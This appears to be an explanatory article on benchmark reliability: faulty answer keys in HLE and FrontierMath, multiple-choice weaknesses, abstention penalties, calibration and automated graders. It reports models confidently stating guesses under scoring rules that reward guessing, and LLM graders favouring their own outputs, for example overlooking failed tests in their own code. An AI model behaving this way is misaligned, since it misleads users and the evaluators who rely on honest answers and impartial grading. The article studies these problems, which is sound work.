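Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen model team, tried to repair the whole test. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and solution separately. Several frontier models also attempted each item eight times. In-house experts then used all this evidence to decide whether the item could stay as it was. If an item seemed fixable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a repair, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. They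 aimed to change each item as little as possible and to keep testing what its author had meant to test.

In one version of the paper, 641 questions were verified without changes and 1,170 were revised, while in another, 668 were verified and 1,143 revised. In both, 689 questions, or 28% of the test, were left uncertain. The auditors could neither confirm nor fix these, for instance because experts still disagreed or because they lacked a specialist who could settle the matter. Most of the doubtful engineering and humanities questions were in this group.

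Many of the more than 1,100 revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all of them corrected a faulty key. The paper's scores can be used to estimate how many revisions went further, because Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on HLE's text-only questions before and after the repairs. They also reported separate results for the questions where they had changed the wording or the answer.

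| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

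For most of these models, the gain on the whole test is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about a quarter of the text-only set. Some of those changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong keys is probably lower, but the 689 uncertain questions presumably include some wrong keys too.

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7 to 10 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 falls outside that range, with a gain of 11.5 points in their table and 10.8 in their text. The repairs did not change the order of the seven models, but they brought some of them closer together. GPT-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 points on the original test and by 3.5 on the repaired one. The faulty key was therefore good enough for ranking the models, but the scores it produced were much too low as estimates of how many expert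 questions they could answer.

The changed questions were also relatively easy. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right after the repairs, compared with 29% on the whole test. The selection effect predicts this, because a sound question had to be hard for models to get into HLE, but an easy one could get in if its key was wrong.

Part of the gain may come from new keys that favour the answers models tend to give, because models helped to flag the suspicious questions and suggested some of the repairs. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The team also builds one of the tested models, Qwen3-Max, though it gained no more than the other models. A new group of experts could settle how much of the gain is real by solving a sample of the changed questions without seeing either key.

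HLE's organisers are planning their own repaired version, HLE-Rolling, which they will update with corrections and new questions. They expect people to switch to it once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

### FrontierMath's 147 faulty problems

Errors can get into a test even in mathematics, where answers should be easier to check because a problem usually has only one and experts can prove it. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with three tiers that run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and a fourth at research level. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to review them before it published new scores.

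The human review led to even more changes. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), on 12 June Epoch corrected 123 problems in the lower tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from the lower tiers and seven from Tier 4. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original set, which had 350 according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

The two figures may count different things, because a problem can need correcting without having a fatal error. Experts had written these problems for a well-funded test, but the errors went unnoticed until AI systems were good enough at mathematics to help find them. Keeping the problems private protects them from leaking, but it also prevents outsiders from reporting mistakes. HLE's questions were public, so FutureHouse could audit them without asking permission.

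### Scores above the ceiling

Faulty questions put a limit on what a score can mean. Suppose 8% of a test's questions are invalid. A perfect model gets the other 92% right, and on the invalid questions it scores only when it happens to match the key. Its total is

score = 92% + 8% × (share of invalid questions on which it matches the key).

If it never matches a faulty key, it scores 92%. To score 96%, it has to match half of them.

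The 8% figure is Epoch AI's estimate for GPQA Diamond, as reported by LabIndex, a site that catalogues benchmarks. The estimate is rough. The same entry quotes Epoch as finding "at least 90% of the benchmark" valid, and another page on the site gives the invalid share as 5–10%.

The highest score that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed on 1 September 2026 was 95.45%, or about 189 of the 198 questions. If 16 questions (8%) are invalid, a model that answered all 182 sound ones correctly would have to match the key on seven of the 16 to reach that score, and more if it missed any sound ones. Random guessing among four options would match the key on about four.

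There are three plausible explanations for such a score, and more than one can be true at once. The first is that fewer questions are invalid than Epoch estimated. If 5% are invalid, a model that answers every valid question correctly has to match the key on about one in ten of the invalid ones to reach the score, which needs no special explanation. If 10% are invalid, it has to match the key on more than half of them. Epoch's estimate is uncertain enough that the score could be either ordinary or suspicious.

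The model may also match the key on an invalid question because it is good at guessing what the author meant. When a question is ambiguous, the author's reading is often the most natural one, and the four options may reveal it. This skill has some uses outside tests, but it isn't knowledge of chemistry.

A model that gives the key's faulty answers may also have memorized them from its training data, since GPQA's questions and answers have been online since 2023. This would weaken the score as evidence more than the other explanations would, because a model that has memorized the faulty answers has probably memorized the correct ones too.

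HLE gives a rough idea of how often models match the answer key on faulty items without a strong reason to. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, the seven models matched the original key 8% to 20% of the time, even though some of those keys were right all along. But most HLE questions need an exact answer, which is harder to match by guessing, so these figures can't rule out innocent explanations for the GPQA results.

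Evaluators can separate the explanations better by checking how models answer the questions where experts agree that the key is plainly wrong, leaving out the ambiguous ones. A model that knows the subject should choose the correct option and be marked wrong. If it keeps choosing the key's wrong option, especially when its reasoning leads to a different one, it is most likely recalling the key. GPQA Diamond has only a handful of such questions, so the result would be suggestive at best.

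### How to audit a key

When an evaluator can't afford to have experts solve every question, the best ones to check first are those on which several strong models agree with each other but disagree with the key. If a test of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys, checking 100 questions at random would find about five of them. Suppose, though, that three models all give the same answer, and it contradicts the key, on 40 of the questions with wrong keys and 60 of those with correct ones. Checking those 100 questions would find 40 wrong keys.

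A workable procedure looks like this:

1. Run several strong models from different developers on every question, several times each. List the questions where they converge on the same answer against the key.
2. Draw a random sample from the rest of the test as well, and mix the two groups so that the experts don't know why they are seeing a question.
3. Have at least two experts solve each question independently, without seeing the key, the author's solution or the models' answers. A plausible worked solution can persuade a tired expert of almost anything.
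4. Where an expert's answer differs from the key, show the arguments to the author and to another specialist, who decides whether to keep, correct or remove the question. If the specialist can't decide, mark it as uncertain.
5. Publish the changes, the rule for making them and the error rate in the random sample. Then rescore every model on the corrected test, and report its score with and without the uncertain questions.

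The random sample in step 2 guards against bias. If evaluators check only the questions where models contradict the key, nearly every correction will raise the models' scores. They will never check the questions that inflate scores because the models made the same mistake as the question's author. The random sample also lets evaluators estimate how many faults remain in the unchecked questions.

Agreement between models can't replace the experts, because models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconception. Zhai and colleagues did not accept even strong agreement as proof. They approved an item only when they had positive evidence that the question and answer were right, and a lack of known faults was not enough. That is a sensible standard for a test of a few hundred questions, where losing ten good questions does less harm than keeping ten bad ones.

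Mathematical proofs can be checked without an answer key. For a newer set of 68 open problems, Epoch AI has models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The problems themselves must still be stated correctly in Lean. An earlier project had translated 50 of them, and Epoch had an AI system translate the other 18. Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that some of the statements may contain errors, in which case a model could correctly prove something other than what was intended.

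## Choosing the answer format and the scoring rule

A computer can't check advice about a gummy loaf of bread the way it checks a Lean proof. For most questions, evaluators have to choose an answer format that a person or a program can mark, and decide how many points to give for a right answer, a wrong answer and an "I don't know". Either choice can change which model scores highest.

### Three answer formats

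The question about the two tins of dough could take several forms. A multiple-choice version could list dead yeast, too little time in the cold, too much salt and a faulty oven as possible explanations for the dense loaf. A short-answer version could be "What slowed the second loaf down?", with "the cold" as the accepted answer. An open-ended version would keep the beginner's wording, and the model would have to infer what the beginner needs to hear.

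| | Multiple choice | Short exact answer | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of marking | Almost nothing | Low, since a program or a model compares the answer with the key | High, since experts write guidance and check the grader |
| Reliability of marking | Near perfect | High if only one answer is right | Depends on the guidance and the grader |
| Room for guessing | 25% with four options, 10% with ten | Small, except for yes/no questions and small numbers | Small, though a vague answer may pick up marks |
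| Likeness to real use | Low, since users rarely supply the options | Fair for looking up facts | Closest to how people use chatbots |

Open answers also leave the most room for partial credit. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen want scores to rise as smoothly as possible with a model's ability, and partial marks show when a model is getting close to a right answer. But marking long answers has its own problems, so short exact answers are a common compromise.

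### Correcting for lucky guesses

GPT-4's 39% on GPQA probably includes some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With *n* options, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/n, which gives k = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

For a score of 39% on four-option questions, *k* is 0.14/0.75, or about 19%. On 100 questions, the model would answer 19 correctly without guessing and get about 20 of the other 81 right by luck.

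The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but a model often knows enough to rule out some options. A model that could always eliminate two of the four options, and guessed between the others, would score 50% on average. The formula would give it credit for knowing a third of the answers, although it was never sure of any.

Adding more options reduces the effect of guessing. With ten options, blind guessing scores only 10% on average, and a score of 39% would correspond to knowing about 32% of the answers and guessing the rest. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, increased the number of options per question from four to ten. More options also take more work to write, and MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write the extra wrong ones.

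### Answering from the options alone

Badly written wrong options can give away the right one. To measure how often this happens, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

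| Benchmark | Expected from chance | Correct from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, an expanded GPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro, on images | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro did worse than MMLU, even though its ten options were meant to reduce guessing. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell apart from the right answer. On MMMU-Pro, the small model got half the answers right from the options alone, without the question or the image.

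The guessing correction doesn't account for any of this. It converts the 39% on MMLU into an estimate that 19% of the answers came from knowledge, the same as for GPT-4 on GPQA, even though this model was not given the questions.

The table shows how much the options reveal to a model trained to exploit them. An ordinary test-taker will probably exploit them less. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, and a model that can see the question may simply answer it. Still, the experiment takes little compute, and anyone writing a multiple-choice test can run it before release and replace the options that give the answer away.

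The order of the options can also affect the score, as Chandak and colleagues note, citing Zheng and colleagues. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions without guessing and picks C on the other 60. If C is right on a quarter of those 60, the model scores 55. If C is right on 40% of them, it scores 64. Shuffling the options removes this advantage on average. A stricter method is to ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and give credit only if all four answers are right. The model then scores 40, the number of questions it can answer without guessing.

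### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues prefer what they call answer matching, in which the model answers the question without seeing any options and a second model judges whether the response means the same as the reference answer. HLE already grades its short-answer questions this way.

They first tested several scoring methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can check free-form answers reliably. They scored one model's responses by each method and measured agreement with the program's marks, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors were in the model's favour, because the model picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without the options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, reached 0.98 when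 it had the answer key and 0.72 when it had to judge the answers without one.

No program can check free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so people graded 800 responses against the answer key. Recent models, when used as graders, agreed with these people about as closely as the people agreed with each other.

Without the options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best of the mid-2025 models in the comparison got about 60%. The ranking also changed, with Meta's Llama-4 Scout dropping sharply and several of OpenAI's smaller models moving up. Part of the explanation may be that models usually try to solve the problem first, then try again if their answer isn't among the options. They can then see from the list that their first answer was wrong, but a user with a real problem usually has no such list to give them. The second attempts also make multiple-choice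 responses longer, so answer matching cost no more overall, even including the cost of running the matcher.

Many existing multiple-choice questions can't be converted to free-response ones. "Which of these statements is true?" can't be answered without the statements, and other questions have several good answers without the options. Only 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions passed the filter for a clear question with a single answer. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or a list of candidates.

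Some evaluators have moved away from multiple choice. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, none of the nine tests in the company's main index is multiple choice.

### What an "I don't know" is worth

An abstention is a response in which a model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model B gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 30. The last column of the table shows the results if model B instead guesses on those 30 and gets one in five right.

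| | Model A | Model B | Model B, if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 | 64 |
| Wrong | 40 | 12 | 36 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% | 64% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 46 | 28 |
| Right, out of those attempted | 60% | 83% | 64% |

Model A has higher accuracy than model B, but model B leads 46 to 20 when each error subtracts a point. Guessing also raises model B's accuracy, since it adds six right answers and the 24 new false statements aren't penalized.

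In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this incentive for much of the problem of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to present guesses as confident answers. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

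Models don't always abstain out of ignorance, and AISI's grade N also covers refusals on ethical grounds. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore find it useful to calculate accuracy both over all questions and over those the model attempted. If a model attempts 20 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 18 right, its accuracy is 90% on the questions it attempted, and the overall figure of 18% is a very poor measure of how much chemistry it knows. Someone has to read the 80 abstentions to find out whether the model lacked knowledge or a tool, or had learned to decline.

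### Setting the penalty

How much should a wrong answer cost? Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than c/(1 + c). If evaluators want models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, they set c/(1 + c) equal to *t*, which gives

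c = t/(1 − t).

| Answer only if more than | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% confident | 0 |
| 25% confident | 1/3 |
| 50% confident | 1 |
| 75% confident | 3 |
| 90% confident | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this must be a slip, since their own formula gives 3. The top row is ordinary accuracy, under which it is always worth guessing. The 25% row is equivalent to the guessing correction. With a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average, and 39 right answers minus a third of 61 wrong ones comes to about 19. Older versions of the American SAT also deducted points for wrong answers.

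Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold *t* and the penalty in the prompt. Otherwise the test partly measures whether a model's tendency to guess or abstain suits an unstated rule. A reasonable *t* might be 90% for a question about drug doses and 30% for a pub quiz, and a model can't adapt to either unless the prompt specifies which applies.

A model can have its own default for when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), when Google's Gemma 27B was given no threshold, it tended to abstain only if its confidence was below about 39%. On a test that takes off a point per error, it would lose points on average by answering when its confidence was 40% or 45%. When the researchers instructed it to use a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose.

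### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single short answer. When *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it, GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score, known as F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among attempted ones. This works out as

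F1 = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions).

Model B gets 116/170, or 68%, while model A gets 60%. This rule rewards abstention, but less than it may seem to. One more attempt, with probability *p* of being correct, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so it raises the score whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. This threshold is lower for weaker models. A model with an F1 of 56% gains by answering any question it has more than a 28% chance of getting right.

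*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA by Google researchers. They cut the test to 1,000 questions, partly because the original had 119 about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and tightened the rules on hedging. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn a point by listing every possible answer. A response that settles on a wrong answer counts as incorrect, however much doubt it expresses.

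Their results from September 2025 show how much the scoring rule matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an F1 of 55.6%. Claude Opus 4 came seventh of 13 with 28.3%, behind DeepSeek R1 with 33.3%. Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54% of those right, whereas DeepSeek attempted nearly all of them and got 34% right. If each error lost a point, Claude would score about 3 out of 100 and move up to fourth, while DeepSeek would score about −31.

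Epoch AI uses the same questions for its *SimpleQA Verified* page but reports plain accuracy, and since 27 August 2026 it has told models to guess ("This is a guessing game, not a test"). Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so their accuracies weren't comparable measures of what they could recall. With the new instruction, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch's figures are now better evidence of how many facts a model can produce, but they no longer show whether it can recognize when to decline a question.

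### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

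In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, so its score was about −10. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on this version, according to Artificial Analysis.

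In October 2026 the company released a new version with 3,000 questions, which leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page at the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The two are a real example of model A and model B. Claude would beat Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. A half-point penalty suits someone who wants an answer whenever the model is more than about a third sure.

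The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. Model A's rate is 100% and model B's is 29%. This rate is misleading by itself because a model can lower it by refusing to answer. In August 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that is a poor source of knowledge.

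Artificial Analysis now includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its main index, with twice as much weight on accuracy. A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so it earns a third of the available marks under this rule. That is more than a model would earn by answering every question and getting 45% right.

### Calibration

A penalty only works as intended if models can tell how likely they are to be right. To test this, evaluators ask a model to state its confidence with each answer, group the answers by confidence, and check how many in each group are right. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of its "70% sure" answers are correct. Here are invented results for 100 answers:

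| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

Calibration error sums up the gaps in one number. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 13 points. Many evaluators instead use the root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root. It is higher here, at about 15 points, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

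Overconfidence like this lowers a model's score when errors carry a penalty. If the model were told to answer only when it was more than 75% confident, with one point for each correct answer and three points off for each error, it would give its 50 most confident answers. It would get 35 right and 15 wrong, for a total of −10. Although it followed the instruction, it would score lower than the zero it would get by answering no questions.

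Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that guesses at random on every four-option question and always reports 25% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated.

HLE's organisers asked models to state their confidence in each answer. In early results (Phan et al., 2025), the root-mean-square calibration error was 89% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1. GPT-4o was right less than 3% of the time, so it must typically have reported a confidence of around 90%.

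These figures overstate how overconfident the models were in general, because of how the organisers chose the questions. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence will get about 900 right. If a filter removes every question it answered correctly, the model will have been 90% confident and wrong on all of the roughly 100 that remain, so its calibration error on the finished test would be about 90%, even with a perfect answer key. Errors in the key make the models look still more overconfident. The HLE results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 rarely reported low confidence on questions they could not answer, but estimating their calibration on ordinary questions would require a set that had not been filtered to remove the ones models got right.

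## Grading open answers automatically

Every scoring rule starts from marks that show which answers are right. A program can produce those marks when the answer is a letter or a number, but 300 words of advice can mix correct and incorrect statements. AISI found it too slow and expensive to have experts grade every response, so its experts write the grading guidance and mark a sample, and a language model marks the rest.

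### Writing the guidance

A criterion such as "gives good advice" is poor guidance because each grader has to decide what good advice is. According to assessment research cited in *ExecRubrics* (2026), vague criteria lead people to mark inconsistently or go by their overall impression. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses a language model to write criteria for questions about patient records, and instructs it to make each criterion answerable with yes or no. For example, a criterion should require the answer to give the patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, because a criterion that the answer "mentions the creatinine value" would also accept a wrong number.

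Here is an invented question with complete guidance:

> I had a flat tyre on my bike, so I put in a new inner tube. An hour later it was flat again. Name two things I should check on the tyre or the wheel before I put in another tube.

| Grade | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Correct | Names at least two of these: (a) something sharp still stuck in the tyre; (b) a cut or split in the tyre; (c) rim tape that has slipped or worn through, so that the spoke holes or spoke ends touch the tube; (d) a rough edge on the rim |
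| Partly correct | Names only one of these |
| Incorrect | Names none of these, or says to fit another tube without checking anything |
| Notes | Different sharp objects count as one point. Other suggestions don't affect the grade, unless following them could burst the tube or hurt the rider. In that case, lower the grade by one step. |

The question asks for two checks on the tyre or the wheel, which is exactly what the guidance rewards.

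| Sample answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Feel round the inside of the tyre for whatever caused the first puncture. Then check that the strip covering the spoke ends hasn't moved." | Correct | It makes points (a) and (c). It doesn't use the words "rim tape", but the meaning is the same. |
| "There's almost certainly a thorn still in the tyre, so turn it inside out and look. Check for broken glass too. Make sure the wheel is on straight, and keep the tyre at the pressure printed on its side." | Partly correct | The thorn and the glass are both point (a), and the other suggestions aren't on the list. |
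| "New tubes are sometimes faulty. Put in another one and see if it holds." | Incorrect | The first sentence is true, but the answer names nothing to check on the tyre or the wheel. |

The note about sharp objects determines the second answer's grade. A grader going by overall impression might well mark that answer highest, because it is the longest and sounds the most thorough. Writers tend to add notes like this after they try to grade a few real answers and disagree about them.

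An expert needs to take part in those trials. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when researchers clarified the grading guidance without using human marks, automated graders agreed more with each other but no more with people.

### AISI's automated grader

The prompt template that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published describes the author of every answer as a scientist, so the grader isn't told whether a person or a model wrote it.

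The grader should use no outside information. It should accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning, and mark an answer incorrect if it contains none of the listed points. If the grader is unsure whether a response is a refusal, it should choose N, for no answer. It should also choose N when the model offers a safer alternative and seems reluctant to address the question. A model that hedges a lot can therefore get many Ns even if it could answer the questions correctly.

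The grader has to write its reasoning before the grade, because a language model produces its reply in order and reasoning written after the grade could not influence it. The template also includes two worked examples of graded answers, which can show the grader how to separate correct answers from partly correct ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that reasoning and worked examples improved the grader significantly, and that changes to the prompt helped more than anything else they tried.

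Another technique is to grade the same answer several times and take the most common grade. This is separate from collecting five responses to each question. AISI found that five gradings are often enough, and that gradings beyond the tenth add much less.

Grading an answer several times and taking the majority grade reduces only random errors. Suppose a grader chooses between two grades and is right 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of five attempts is right 94% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 99% of the time, so further attempts would add almost nothing. But if the grader misreads the guidance for a particular question and is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time.

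### Validating the grader

The experts AISI uses to check the grader typically have PhDs in the subject. AISI sometimes has several of them grade the same response, because experts make mistakes and disagreement between them can reveal poor guidance. As with elicitation, evaluators should tune the grader's prompt on some answers and measure its final agreement with the experts on others.

It also helps to decide in advance how much agreement is enough. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently judged 159 answers against each criterion, and their majority verdict was the reference mark. The grader would pass if its score was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if the confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average. The second condition is flawed because a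 smaller sample widens the interval and makes it easier to pass.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of answers that get the same grade from both graders. It can be very misleading when most answers deserve the same grade. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between graders with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

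An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers. Both say "correct" on 88, both say "incorrect" on 2, and they differ on 10, so the observed disagreement is 10%.

Together they have given 200 grades. The number of "correct" grades is 2 × 88 + 10 = 186, and the other 14 are "incorrect". If someone drew two of the 200 grades at random, the chance that they differed would be

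2 × 186 × 14 / (200 × 199) = 13.1%.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 10/13.1, or about 0.24. The graders agree on 90% of the answers, but they would have agreed on 87% if they had assigned the same mix of grades at random. The next table compares this case with two others that have the same raw agreement.

| | Mostly correct answers | Half correct, half incorrect | One grader always says "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
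| Both say "correct" | 88 | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected disagreement | 13.1% | 50.3% | 9.5% |
| Alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the last column, one grader could be marking every answer correct without reading it, and raw agreement would still be 90%. AISI usually gets an alpha of 0.75 to 0.90 on its finished question sets, depending on where the responses come from. It also favors alpha because it can account for the order of grades, so that a disagreement between correct and incorrect counts for more than one between correct and partly correct.

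An alpha of 0.24 doesn't prove that a grader is bad. In the first column, only 12 answers received an "incorrect" from anyone, which is very little evidence about how well the graders recognize wrong answers. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing a sample with plenty of answers at each grade.

A grader that works on one model's answers may fail on another's, since a stronger model may make subtler mistakes. AISI therefore generally repeats its 50-answer check when a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. If the true agreement is 90%, agreement in a sample of 50 will usually fall between 82% and 98%, so the check can catch a broken grader but not a small bias.

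### Bias towards a model's own answers

A grader that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores but doesn't change how the models compare, while one that is stricter with some models than others can change which model comes first. Many graders are also among the models being tested, or closely related to them.

AISI checked whether graders favour their own outputs by comparing the share of answers that experts marked correct with the share that the grader marked correct, for people and for different models. In 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported no evidence of this so far.

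Later studies did find such a bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. All eight models did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, and the bias remained when they ranked without a list of criteria. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

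AISI's grader instead marks one answer at a time against detailed guidance, which leaves less room for taste than ranking eight answers by overall clinical judgment. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) partly supports this explanation. On a test of following instructions, it found much more self-preference when graders compared two answers directly than when they checked answers against criteria.

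The bias persisted even when the criteria were objective. In one experiment, the criteria were tests that code had to pass, so a program could determine whether it had. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On health questions, GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher than a panel of graders did. Some other models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

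AISI's result is therefore weak evidence that its graders were unbiased. In a sample of 50 answers, four points is two answers, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The result also predates the models in both later studies. Using a panel of graders from different developers reduces self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains.

### Length and human answers

Some graders reward length. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers got high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. The same graders tended to prefer AI answers to clinicians' answers, apparently more because of length and wording than because they recognized them as AI-written.

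A longer answer may deserve a higher mark because it covers more, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence that the grader favours length itself. A better check is to pad some answers with true but irrelevant sentences and see whether their grades rise. In the bicycle example, the remark about keeping the wheel straight should earn no marks. Some tests adjust scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' queries, has a length-adjusted score.

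Evaluators can also correct a biased grader with a small sample of human marks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a student who asks a model for plainer, shorter feedback without realizing that the automated grader gives long texts higher marks. Suppose the grader gives the long version an average of 18 out of 25 and the short version 16. People then mark a sample of both and, on average, give the long texts one point less than the grader did and the short texts two points more. The corrected averages are 17 for the long version and 18 for the short one. The human sample has to be random, and the correction is only as reliable as that sample.

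Bias against human answers matters most when evaluators compare models with experts. If a grader marks a tenth of the experts' correct answers as wrong but none of the model's, a model that is only as accurate as the experts can appear to beat them.

### "LLM judges on trial"

Alpha can't show whether graders disagree at random or because one of them is consistently biased. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduced a statistical framework that separates the two. The full paper is Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*. The following invented averages, out of 10, show the basic idea:

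| Grader | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Grader built on model A | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Grader built on model B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

Both automated graders are one point stricter than the expert on average, which is harmless when comparing the two models. Each also moves the gap by one point in favour of its own model, which is not. The framework estimates these effects together by treating each score as a sum:

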